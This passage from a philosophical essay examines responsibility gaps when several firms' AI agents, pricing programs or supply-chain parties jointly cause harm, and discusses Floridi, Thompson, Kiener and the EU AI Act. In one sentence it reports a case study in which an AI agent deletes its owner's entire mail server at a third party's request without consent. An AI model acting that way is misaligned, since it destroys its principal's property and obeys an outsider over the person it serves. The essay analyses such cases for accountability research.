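A firm could also slow its agent down instead of stopping it. An equal share of the service's capacity is 250 requests a minute, and the service would hold if all four firms kept to that. But a firm that sends 250 while its rivals each send 400 is still a cause, since its requests and those of two rivals come to 1,050, which is over capacity. To be sure of not being a cause, it would have to send no more than 200. It seems unreasonable to ask a firm to take less than its share because others are taking more, and if so, the firm that sent 250 is excused. The arithmetic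 shows which alternatives would have kept the firm from being a cause, but someone still has to judge how much restraint it owed.

This analysis treats each firm as a single decision-maker, but several people inside it chose and configured the agent, so one would have to apply the conditions to each of them. Whether the agent itself could meet the agency condition is disputed.

### When no firm knows about the others

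Now suppose that none of the four firms knows about the others. Each believes that its agent is the service's only heavy user and that 400 requests a minute are harmless. All four are still causes by the NESS test. But given what each firm believes, it has no chance of being a cause whether it runs its agent or stays out. No alternative looks safer, so no firm meets the avoidance condition and nobody is responsible.

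Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void. A responsibility void occurs when several people's acts produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. It is epistemic when each person believes, falsely but justifiably, that the dangerous combination of acts has zero probability. In earlier work they argued that epistemic voids require such peculiar circumstances that they are not a worry, but they later conceded that this argument is not very convincing outside committees. Committee members at least know that the other members exist, whereas firms with AI agents on the open internet may not know about each other.

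The excuse works only if the firm is justified in believing that it is the only customer, and a firm that uses a public service rarely is. Once it admits that there may be three others, its chance of being a cause when it runs is no longer zero. If each of the others runs with probability *p*, that chance is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 1/2 when *p* is one half and about 3 in 10,000 when *p* is one in a hundred. Staying out still carries no chance of being a cause, so the firm formally has a safer alternative in both cases. But few people would call it reasonable to give up a useful service to avoid a risk of 3 in 10,000.

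By Thompson's standard for executives, the firm can be held responsible if it should have known that overloads of this kind were probable, even if it did not know about these three rivals or that they would all run that morning. It should have known this if, for instance, the operator had published a limit that all its customers shared. If the operator had instead promised each customer its own capacity, the firm's ignorance would be a good excuse.

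In that case the operator knew something that the firms did not, and the void may come from leaving the operator out of the analysis. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that the result depends on whose conduct the analyst chooses to consider. A committee member who voted against a bad decision may look innocent if one considers only the vote, but not if one also considers the member's agreement to join, without which the committee could not have met. Counting the operator as a fifth party adds someone who could have limited every customer to 250 requests a minute and who knew how many customers there were. Before concluding that nobody is responsible, one should check whether somebody further back made the harm possible and could have known it.

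### Voids, fragmentation and dictators

Some voids arise even when people know about each other. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agreed to meet but forgot to say where. Each knows that the other is equally likely to go to Grand Central Station or Café Central. They go to different places and miss each other. Each is responsible for where he went, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because the other choice was just as likely to lead to it.

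Philip Pettit, a philosopher who argues that groups can be responsible when no member is, gives a more contentious example. Three workers vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. The rules split the decision into three questions about whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. One worker votes no on the pay, another on the device and the third on the danger. Each question passes by two votes to one, so all three lose pay although each thinks they should not. Pettit concludes that only the group is to blame. Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have voted no on every question and so avoided being a cause of the outcome. If such tactical voting is reasonable, all three are responsible. If it is not, as one might say of experts appointed to give their honest opinion, Pettit is right that no individual is responsible.

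Different people can also be responsible for different features of one outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. For example, a university department is hiring an economist. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The three tie, and the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. By the NESS test, everyone who voted for Alice or Charlie helped to cause the tie and so helped Ben get the job. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have been less likely to lead to that. But this member is not responsible for the hiring of a man, since voting for the only woman was the best way to avoid it. By the same reasoning, a member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every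 feature of the result.

They then prove a theorem about decision procedures with at least three possible outcomes. They define a dictator as someone who can force any of the outcomes, whatever everybody else does. A procedure without a dictator cannot exclude both voids and fragmentation.

The argument starts from the fact that people who have done all they can to bring about a result are not responsible if it does not happen. When three people each do their utmost for a different result, those who lose have different excuses. Ruling out fragmentation requires treating a person with an excuse for one feature of the outcome as responsible for none of it. Ruling out voids as well requires that somebody be responsible for all of it. Braham and van Hees show that both requirements can be met in every possible case only if one person has the power to settle the matter alone.

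The theorem shows only that every procedure without a dictator *can* produce a void or fragmentation, and many particular decisions will produce neither. It also covers every feature of an outcome, including trivial ones such as whether the successful candidate is bald. Braham and van Hees accept that it would not matter if no one were responsible for the candidate's baldness, but answer that their proof does not depend on including every feature, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to trivial ones.

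For the four firms, the nearest thing to a dictator would be an operator that admitted or refused every request. That might suit one service, but most AI agents on the open internet have no such overseer. Braham and van Hees also reject dictators in general, because a dictator concentrates power and loses the knowledge other participants bring. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids. They mention the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, where a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility.

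Fragmenting responsibility is often harmless. The maker of the Therac-25 radiation machine can answer for its exaggerated safety analysis, and the hospitals can answer for their own negligence. But fragmentation has drawbacks. Deciding whether Charlie's supporter is less responsible than the chair requires weighing different features of the appointment, and anyone who wants to escape blame can dispute the weights. Members with equal votes can also end up with unequal responsibility.

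Elections illustrate a further drawback. In the US presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes there. Braham and van Hees find that Nader's supporters in those states were responsible for Bush's victory, because a vote for Gore would have been less likely to help cause it. Most of them were politically much closer to Gore than to Bush. Yet if they had voted for Gore, they would have become responsible for Nader's defeat. They could not vote for what they believed in without being responsible for the result they least wanted.

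### Deciding in turn

Recent work in logic and computer science uses a stricter definition, under which a party is responsible for a harm only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. None of the four firms had such a strategy, since the other three could always have brought the service down.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, apply the strict definition to prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test proves the prisoner innocent after the execution. Neither party could have guaranteed clemency alone, so neither is responsible on the strict definition. Both are responsible on Braham and van Hees's conditions, because each refusal was enough to ensure the execution and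 each party could have supported clemency. Braham and van Hees's answer is more believable as a judgement of blame. The strict definition is more useful for designing a procedure, because it identifies anyone who could have prevented the harm alone.

One way to give somebody that power is to make people act in a fixed order, each knowing what those before them have done. Traffic law does this with "give way" signs, so after a collision there is usually one driver who could have avoided it. The method does not always work. If the clemency board decides first and refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and if the board supports the petition, the governor can still refuse.

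It works only partly for the four firms. Suppose they start their agents one after another, and each can see how many are already running. If the fourth firm starts its agent when two are already running, it is responsible, because it could have kept the total at 800. But if the first three firms all start, the service will fail whatever the fourth does. None of those three could have guaranteed a better result, because if any one of them had stayed out, the other three firms could still have started their agents and made the service fail.

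Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, deal with such cases by looking for whoever is responsible for the gap itself. If an academic conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reviews it, the reviewer is responsible. If the conference's chair never assigned a reviewer, nobody is responsible for the missing review in the ordinary way, but the chair is responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. Each of the first three firms has it. If any one of them had stayed out, the service could have failed only if the fourth firm had knowingly pushed it over the limit, which would have made the fourth firm responsible.

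They prove that if each party acts once, in a fixed order, and the harm was avoidable at the outset, then somebody is always responsible at some order, no higher than the number of parties. This result appeals to anyone who wants to hold individuals responsible, because it leaves no responsibility gap under these conditions. But responsibility is weaker at the higher orders. Someone responsible at the third order has failed to ensure that somebody would be responsible at the first or second, and it is hard to imagine a court blaming anyone for that. The result also assumes that everyone can see the earlier moves, but firms that do not know of one another cannot see each other's moves. Jiang and Naumov show that checking whether a procedure leaves a gap is computationally very hard in general, and becomes harder as higher orders are allowed.

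Other researchers developed the main rival to higher-order responsibility, which is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Any two of the four firms form such a group, since two abstentions would have kept the total at 800. There are six such pairs, and each can blame the other five. Jiang and Naumov object that the members of such a group can also blame one another. They prefer their own approach because it promotes individual accountability, though in this case it also makes more than one firm responsible, three in all.

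Researchers disagree about whether it is good for several parties to be responsible at once. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, treat it as a defect because each party can blame the others. They use "diffusion" to mean this sharing of responsibility, not the psychological tendency to do less when others share a task. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Naumov and Tao prove that when parties act in turn with full knowledge of earlier moves, a procedure can prevent shared responsibility only if the parties' choices always lead to a point where one of them decides alone. They call this an elected dictatorship. With only two parties, such a procedure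 must make one of them a dictator from the start.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, want at least *k* parties to be responsible for every possible harm, each of whom could have prevented it alone. They call this peer *k*-oversight. In their example, a company has six factories around three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die only if all four factories that can reach it dump there. If one AI agent directs all six factories, it can always save the fish, but nobody can make up for its mistakes. The company could instead give the first three factories to one agent and the other three to a second. Either agent can then send one load to each lake. The other agent can add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives four. Each agent can therefore protect the fish even if the other malfunctions,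 and if the fish die, both are responsible.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some way of dividing control achieves *k*-oversight, then *k* agents are enough to achieve it. They also give a method for finding such a division that is efficient relative to the size of a complete map of the possible sequences of choices, but that map can be enormous. Even the six factories, with two choices each, have 64 possible endings. The method also works only if a designer can hand out control, as the company that owns the factories can. The four firms have no such designer, unless the operator of the service takes on that role.

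### What remains after everyone has been blamed

Thompson says that people can and should pursue individual responsibility much further than they usually do. But he concedes that the harm can exceed all the individual faults put together. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill or the financial crisis, an inquiry can find many people who made mistakes. Those who directly caused the harm were no more culpable than others higher up, and sometimes less so. Yet each senior person's errors still "pale in comparison" with the damage.

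Game theory does not remove this limit. Braham and van Hees identify who bears some responsibility for an outcome but expressly decline to say how much. Suppose the service that the four firms overloaded also handled bookings for a network of clinics, and patients missed urgent treatment. All four firms may meet all three conditions for responsibility for the outage. But each firm's lapse was leaving an agent running without checking a published limit, and four such lapses do not seem to add up to the harm the patients suffered.

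One could answer that blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided, so each firm may be fully responsible for the whole outage. Michael Davis's view that blame need not shrink as more people take part lends this some support. But holding each firm responsible for the whole harm would be out of proportion to what it did wrong, and Thompson objected to that disproportion. The overseers Thompson proposes would have a duty for the future, but appointing them does not make anyone responsible for the part of the patients' harm that exceeds the firms' faults.

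## The view that everyone who contributed is responsible, at fault or not

Thompson would leave part of the harm to the clinics' patients unattributed. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, instead proposes holding every contributor responsible for the whole result by default, whether or not they did anything wrong.

### Harm from harmless acts

Floridi calls a morally good or bad result a *distributed moral action* when it comes from acts that are each morally neutral. He counts an act as neutral if it has no moral significance or too little to matter. He needs to include the second kind because almost any act, even scratching a foot, could do harm given the right chain of causes.

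Suppose Alice and Bob sell the same textbook online, and each uses a program to set the price. Alice delivers faster, so her program charges 30 per cent more than Bob. Bob wants to be the cheapest, so his program charges 1 per cent less than Alice. Both are ordinary pricing rules. But each time the two programs run, both prices rise by about 29 per cent. If they run once a day, Bob's £20 book costs about £117 after a week, and students who need it for an exam have to pay that.

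Small acts can also add up to something good. *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) describes a British bank's credit cards, which earned a charity £15 for each new account and 25 pence for every £100 spent. A single purchase made almost no difference, but the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million for the charity between 1994 and 2007.

Floridi thinks ethics has neglected such results because it concentrates on intention, and a person can intend a cause without intending its effects. If Alice means to charge a premium, and the premium makes a student drop a course, it does not follow that Alice meant the student to drop it. Likewise, if Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that they meant to cause *C*.

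He then describes how an ethics built on intention fails when nobody intended *C*. Such an ethics exists to reward and punish individuals, and punishing people for what they did not intend would be arbitrary and would not guide their choices, so it holds nobody responsible for *C*.

This oversimplifies ethics in general. Thompson's volitional criterion covers what a person should have known, so he could blame Alice for not checking her prices for a week. Floridi's argument applies most clearly when nobody was even careless, which is also when there is a gap in blame by van de Poel's definition.

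### Passing responsibility back

Floridi avoids the problem by starting with whoever or whatever the result affects. He imagines a simple machine whose inputs move it between four states, and stipulates that one is bad, two are neutral and one is good. An observer can tell that the machine has ended up in the bad state without knowing who pressed which button, or why. The observer can then ask who caused the change.

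To answer that, Floridi pictures the group as a layered network, like the artificial neural networks used in machine learning. Past events and choices go in at one side, the members interact in the middle, and the result comes out at the other side. A member must be able to regulate its own actions, interact with others and learn. He thinks some artificial agents qualify, which other philosophers dispute. His method has five steps, which would apply to the textbook as follows:

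1. Identify the result, which is that students are overpaying.
2. Identify the network that caused it, which includes at least Alice and Bob.
3. Hold each member, by default, equally and maximally responsible.
4. Correct the result, for example by giving both programs a maximum price.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

The third step is modelled on **back propagation**, the usual way of training a neural network. A training program compares the network's output with the desired output, then works backwards through the layers, adjusting the connections to reduce the error. Floridi likewise passes responsibility back from the result to the people and programs behind it, whose behaviour is then adjusted through laws, codes of conduct and incentives.

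Under **strict liability**, causing a harm can be enough to make someone liable. The law applies this standard to people who keep animals and makers of defective products, among others. Floridi adapts the idea to morality, making each contributor answerable for the result whatever it intended, whether or not legal penalties follow. He assigns this responsibility to the individual members, not to the network as a whole.

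**Common knowledge** is meant to prevent the harm. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement can make something common knowledge. If Alice alone knew that she would answer for the spiral, she might cap her own price but would have no reason to expect Bob to cap his. If the rule is common knowledge, each can expect the other to be careful, and can object if the other is not. Floridi hopes that people who know they will all be responsible will restrain themselves and one another, so that nobody has to correct anything afterwards.

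### Three cyclists and four boats

One of Floridi's two examples from Dutch law concerns traffic rules that allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held each of three cyclists riding abreast entirely responsible, not only the one who had joined the other two, because any of them could easily put the situation right. Cyclists riding in a pair therefore have to avoid being joined by a third, just as a third has to avoid joining them.

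On the river Merwede, up to three ships were allowed to moor side by side outside a harbour. In 1931 the same court held only the fourth ship responsible when it had moored next to three others. The other three would have found it much harder to put things right.

Floridi uses the boats to show that applying his rule takes judgement, but they also show a difficulty in it. All four boats were needed to break the limit, so causation alone would make all four responsible. The court distinguished the boats from the cyclists by how easily each party could have acted differently, which is close to Braham and van Hees's avoidance condition.

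Floridi answers the charge that his scheme is unrealistic by saying that people already use a crude version of it when they blame chief executives, ministers and generals for subordinates' mistakes that those leaders knew nothing about. He would spread that responsibility over everyone relevant. This is weak support, since Thompson objected to blaming leaders because it ignores what they knew and could do.

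He adds that the more people are responsible, the more likely it is that one of them will call for caution. That depends on whether people become less likely to speak up when they are one of many. If each of five people has a 10 per cent chance of speaking up, independently of the others, the chance that somebody does is 41 per cent. With twenty such people it is 88 per cent. But if each of the twenty has only a 2 per cent chance, because each expects someone else to speak up, it is 33 per cent.

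Floridi concedes that some people will bear more of the burden of caution than others. Some cyclists may decide never to ride in a pair, while a reckless one joins whichever pair he likes and leaves the other two to separate. He suggests three corrections. The reckless cyclist can still be individually to blame for his recklessness, incentives can reduce the imbalance, and the other two can complain to him about the fine. A related worry is that people will stop taking part in anything useful, as if herders abandoned a common pasture for fear of being held responsible for its ruin. Floridi suggests something like insurance, so that people can take reasonable risks.

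### Fairness to the careful

Suppose again that one of the four firms keeps to its equal share of the service's capacity while its rivals exceed theirs. It still helps bring the service down, so Floridi's default makes it as responsible as the others.

Floridi accepts that this can be unfair. He calls a case tragic when a person is responsible for a harm they could not have prevented. He cites the legal theorist Tony Honoré, who argued that people answer for the outcomes of their actions, even those due to bad luck, because they acted. When the case is not tragic, Floridi relies on fair warning. The cyclists know the rule, so they can avoid breaking it.

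Fair warning helps less when someone cannot easily leave. Floridi admits in a footnote that a successful executive can challenge a boss's immoral proposal, or resign, much more easily than a young employee can. Fair warning also helps less when someone cannot see who else is in the group. A cyclist sees the third rider arrive, but a firm can know the general rule that all contributors will answer for an overload without knowing that three other firms are about to start their agents. It can only be cautious all the time, at some cost to its business.

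The best defence of the view asks less of contributors who took care than of those at fault. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener distinguishes having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care. According to Kiener, people are answerable in this way for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

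Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. On this view, Carol and Dan must both answer to anyone hurt, though a short answer can be enough if both were careful.

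This is a more plausible demand on the firm that kept to its share. It can explain to the patients what it did and show that it was careful. But Kiener secures fairness by giving up the part of Floridi's view that makes contributors open to moral praise and blame for the result. In Kiener's version, there may still be nobody to blame. He replies that people who complain of a responsibility gap have to explain why blame is needed once everyone involved has properly answered. Blame can still follow if the answers reveal a fault.

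### Where the chain of contributors ends

Floridi calls identifying the network conceptually uncontroversial, though hard and sometimes impossible in practice. He leaves the choice of a theory of causation to future work. Without one, it is hard to say who helped raise the price of the textbook. Alice and Bob did, and so did whoever wrote their programs. It is less clear whether the marketplace did by displaying the prices that each program read, or the students by buying the book at £60 and so keeping sales going, or the book's author by writing something that people needed.

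Floridi cannot use the obvious solution of ignoring negligible contributions, because his theory is about what happens when many morally neutral acts combine. In his 2012 article, an act can be neutral because it has no moral value, because it has too little, or because other acts cancel it out. Excluding people because their part was tiny would therefore remove the people he wants to include.

Kiener's second condition is more useful. The author had no obligation to guard against overpricing by booksellers, so the condition excludes the author and probably the students too. It excludes far fewer people in the case of AI, because Kiener thinks that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against its normal risks. On Moltbook, that obligation would apply to the owner of every agent that contributed to a harm.

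Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, which creates a dilemma. Nobody has the means to make thousands of people answer, and picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that someone suitable step forward to take responsibility, so that others can hold that person answerable without injustice. But this depends on someone volunteering, and Nissenbaum worried that nobody would.

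*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* argues that the chain of responsibility in a system of many AI agents may have no unique and logical end, and that people will more likely have to compromise, based on a reasonable assessment of what the various agents implicitly intended. Such a compromise would bring back intention, which Floridi had set aside.

Floridi could reply that the cut-off depends on the purpose of the analysis, since he prefers to analyse causes relative to a purpose. His purpose is to improve the result, so a contributor would count if changing their behaviour would help to correct it. Alice, Bob and the marketplace would count, because each could impose a maximum price, but a student who bought one copy would not. This rule is workable, but it selects people by what they can do about a harm instead of whether they helped to cause it.

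### How to distribute it

Mark Coeckelbergh raises probably the best-known objection in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. He responds to a later article by Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, which states that distributed agency brings distributed responsibility. Coeckelbergh finds this a good conceptual answer to the problem of many hands, but says it does not settle how to distribute the responsibility in practice. People may not know who contributed what, or how much. Some contributors may be more responsible than others, and some have an interest in misrepresenting their part. An investigator also has to find out when each person contributed, and software can have a long history.

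Coeckelbergh's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. After exchanges with users, it began to produce racist and misogynistic comments, and Microsoft shut it down. Researchers who analysed the case held mainly the designers, the developers and those who decided to release the bot responsible. Coeckelbergh is not sure why the users should be so much less responsible, but he takes the case to show that responsibility need not be distributed equally.

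The 2016 article does contain a rule that each contributor has all of the responsibility. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, likewise holds that a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, which is close to Davis's view of blame. The rule also has practical advantages, since nobody has to measure contributions and a company gains nothing by playing down the size of its part.

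A company could still deny having taken part. Because each contributor has to prove its own exemption, the rule also favours those who keep good records. A large company can produce logs showing that its system was idle that morning, but an ordinary user may have no such records.

Starting from equal and maximal responsibility can also be absurd. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos*, an AI agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The owner contributed to the loss by running the agent. If the rule covers cases like this, the victim starts out as responsible as the person who made the request and has to argue for an exemption.

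Back propagation changes some parts of a network more than others. The training program calculates how much a small change in each connection's weight would change the error, and adjusts each weight accordingly, so connections that made little difference hardly change. Followed closely, Floridi's analogy supports unequal responsibility. He allows for something like this when he suggests that responsibility could be proportional to each agent's ability to avoid the harm, which would cover the cases between the cyclists and the boats. But somebody would then have to measure that ability, which raises Coeckelbergh's question again.

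### Rules for AI agents

Recent proposals for AI agents mostly keep Floridi's wide network but drop his equal shares. The most exact, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses "provenance" to mean a record of how each party influenced what an agent did. It defines a party's contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability had that party's decisions been removed. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed party in its role could have foreseen the harm, and zero if not. The shares add up to 1, with any remainder going to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring, but failed to do so.

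Hu and colleagues illustrate their view with an agent that carries out tasks on websites. A monitoring program flags a badly aimed search and, later, a detour to an outside search engine. They trace the first to the developer of an add-on, who set no limits on searching, and the second to a platform operator, who did not restrict where the agent could go. They also hold the agent's developer partly responsible for not testing the combination. The user has almost no responsibility, unless they had authorised the behaviour or been told of the risk. Under Floridi's default, the user who started the task would be as responsible as the rest.

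The formula is less reliable when more parties contributed than were needed to cause the harm. One example involves only the firms that overloaded the service by sending 400 requests a minute each, assuming that each could have foreseen the failure.

| Firms running | Requests | Requests without one firm | Each firm's contribution | Each firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 (fails) | 800 (holds) | 1 | 1/3 |
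| 4 | 1,600 (fails) | 1,200 (fails) | 0 | 0 |

Three firms share responsibility equally, but if a fourth joins in, none of the four has any. All of it then passes to any institutions that could have prevented the overload. This happens because the formula is a version of the but-for test, and using the NESS test instead would avoid it. Floridi's rule makes all the firms responsible in both rows.

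Gong (2025) proposes a narrower rule for cases in which nobody seems responsible. Responsibility should go primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. Alice and Bob both qualify, because each handed pricing to a program in the hope of profit, but a student who bought the book does not. This is a fairer cut-off than bare causation, because it asks people to answer for a risk they chose to take for their own gain. However, it would miss a volunteer who releases a risky tool without expecting to benefit. Gong also argues that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions. That is doubtful when the harm arises only from a combination of systems that were each under their owner's control.

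Naoe (2025) also spreads responsibility across the network, but unevenly and partly by role. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* rejects the idea that machines share any responsibility. It argues that responsibility gaps appear because many people build and run AI systems without clear lines of accountability between them, and that the remedy is to keep each person's contribution traceable and each person liable.

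*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers treating a group of agents as one legal entity, much as company law makes a firm liable in place of its employees. Floridi avoids this because he wants each member to have a reason to prevent the harm. Also, unlike a company, Alice's and Bob's pricing programs have no shared assets, officers or registered address, so a court that wanted to hold the pair liable as a single entity would first need somebody to set one up.

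## The view that duties must be assigned in advance

Floridi would hold every contributor responsible for a harm, hoping that the prospect makes them all careful. Thompson would give named people the job of preventing it, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the job is neglected. He calls this design responsibility because it concerns how people have organised an activity rather than who caused a particular outcome.

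### Named overseers

Thompson turns to design because even thorough blaming of individuals can leave part of a large harm unattributed. He thinks many disasters result from defects in an organisation's structure or in its dealings with others. Once people can see the effects of such a defect, somebody can correct it. A person who has the knowledge and authority to correct it but does nothing may be responsible for the harm that follows, even if it is very large.

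Searching for whoever designed a defective structure raises the problem of many hands again, because many people shaped it over a long time and some have left. Knowledge of the defect and the power to fix it were sometimes held by different people. Thompson therefore focuses mainly on responsibility for the future. He argues that after a failure, an inquiry should separate individual errors from structural defects. The organisation should then name particular people to monitor its structure and to change it or recommend changes.

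Suppose the operator of the online service that the four firms overloaded had given one engineer the job of preventing overloads. She sent none of the requests that brought the service down, but if she knew that its customers' AI agents could together overload it and did nothing, she is responsible for leaving the defect in place. Assigning the duty in advance also makes it easier to match blame to harm. Each firm's lapse seemed too small for what the clinics' patients suffered. The engineer's lapse was also a single omission, but she can be blamed more for it because preventing overloads was her job.

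Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, which rules out the two excuses in his volitional criterion, compulsion and ignorance. The pressure that threatens independence may come from money, as when officials hope for jobs in the industry they regulate, or from a legitimate goal that competes with safety. Overseers also need to know about patterns that have not yet caused trouble, and people usually learn about these by working in an organisation and keeping friends there. An overseer may therefore have to give up some independence to become better informed.

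Thompson wants new offices whose holders have the specific task of oversight, since he thinks adding it to the duties of existing staff is not enough. He admits the irony of answering a problem of many hands by adding more hands. Making one agent the safety lead in a team of AI agents applies the same idea on a small scale.

### Terrorism, oil and bond ratings

Thompson applies the idea to three failures that official commissions investigated. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress created a bipartisan commission of ten members, which produced a detailed account but declined to blame individuals. One of its two chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. The commissioners instead identified a "failure of imagination", a finding that gives reformers little to act on beyond urging people to be more imaginative.

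Thompson thinks that reformers need to know who decided what, even if they don't want to punish anyone. For example, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had more regular access to the president under Bill Clinton than under George W. Bush. If a senior official neglected Clarke's warnings, the remedy may be a better official. If the post gave its holder too little access, the next adviser would have the same problem. The 9/11 Commission recommended a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordination, but the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

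The Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010 showed the danger of giving an overseer conflicting tasks. The Minerals Management Service, the main US agency regulating the drilling, also had to encourage it. The agency granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations, and its top officials had close ties to the industry. Thompson thinks that promoting drilling would probably have taken priority over safety even without the corruption. The government later split the agency into three.

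Still, the people who understand drilling best tend to share the industry's outlook. Thompson therefore supports adding a citizens' council, like the one set up in Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, whose members would be more willing to challenge the experts. He calls this horizontal oversight because neither the council nor the regulator is in charge of the other.

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, the rating agencies, private firms such as Moody's that judge how risky securities are, failed as overseers. The banks selling the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Some analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities. Thompson favours a plan that the US Senate adopted in 2010 but Congress left out of the final law. An independent board would have assigned an agency to each new issue of asset-backed bonds,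 based on the agency's record, and the bank would have paid whether it liked the rating or not. This is vertical oversight, with one body above another. It need not lead to an endless series of overseers, because the board would not repeat the agencies' work.

Thompson offers these cases as illustrations, not full assessments. They show convincingly how oversight fails when the overseer lacks authority, independence or knowledge. They contain little evidence that good oversight prevents disasters, because the intelligence director lacked power and Congress never created the rating board or required citizens' councils in other regions. In each case the government had authority over the bodies involved and could have reorganised them, whereas many harms from AI arise between companies that have no such common authority.

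### Supply chains that nobody controls

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how several organisations produce AI products together by passing data between the systems each one controls. For example, companies have sold universities exam-monitoring software that uses Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition works badly for some groups of students, so will the monitoring. The university can see which students the software wrongly flags, but it cannot inspect or alter the model. Amazon controls the model but may know nothing about the exams.

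When Nissenbaum wrote in 1996, a company that bought a program had its own copy. Now the supplier often runs the component on its own computers, under a contract that lets it change or withdraw the service at will. Like the older software licences, the contract typically disclaims legal responsibility. A small customer is in a poor position to demand better terms or more information, because it may depend on the supplier for its whole business and the supplier barely depends on any one customer.

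A company can usually identify the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with in turn, but not those beyond. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. Chains can also change from one use to the next. A camera system that detects a face may send the picture to another company for identification, and the result may set off a third company's alarm. If no face appears, neither company takes part. Even an overseer with full access might not know who is involved until the event is over. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a recent attempt to trace how these organisations are connected, still describes the evidence as relatively underdeveloped.

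This weakens the duty that lawmakers most often impose in advance, which is to assess a system's risks before using it. A proper assessment requires knowing both how the developers built the system and how people will use it, and often nobody knows both. Suppliers could ask customers about their plans, as banks do, but Cobbe and colleagues think such checks would tell a supplier about only one or two more steps in the supply chain.

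They conclude that typically no one controls a whole chain. They would assign duties according to what each company does and controls, paying particular attention to the few large providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, on which many chains depend. This is fairer than placing every duty on the last company in the chain. But it assigns people only to the parts, so there may still be no one overseeing a defect that appears only when the parts work together.

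### Roles in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to assign such duties by law. It assigns them by role, and how demanding they are depends on the type of AI. Two of these types are general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

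| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document training and testing, and inform the firms that build on the model. For models that pose systemic risks, also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the data fed into it, monitor it, keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge |
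| Maker of a tool that an agent uses | None under these roles |

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

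When they do apply, they will not cover everything that can go wrong. A program built only to set the price of textbooks would not be high-risk, so Alice and Bob would have none of the duties of providers or deployers of high-risk systems. An agent built on a general-purpose model is harder to classify. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials suggest such uses.

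Under an earlier draft of the Act, a company that used an AI service for a purpose its supplier had not intended would become responsible for how the supplier had trained and tested the system. Cobbe and colleagues criticised this because the company could not check that training and testing. They feared that such companies would pretend to comply.

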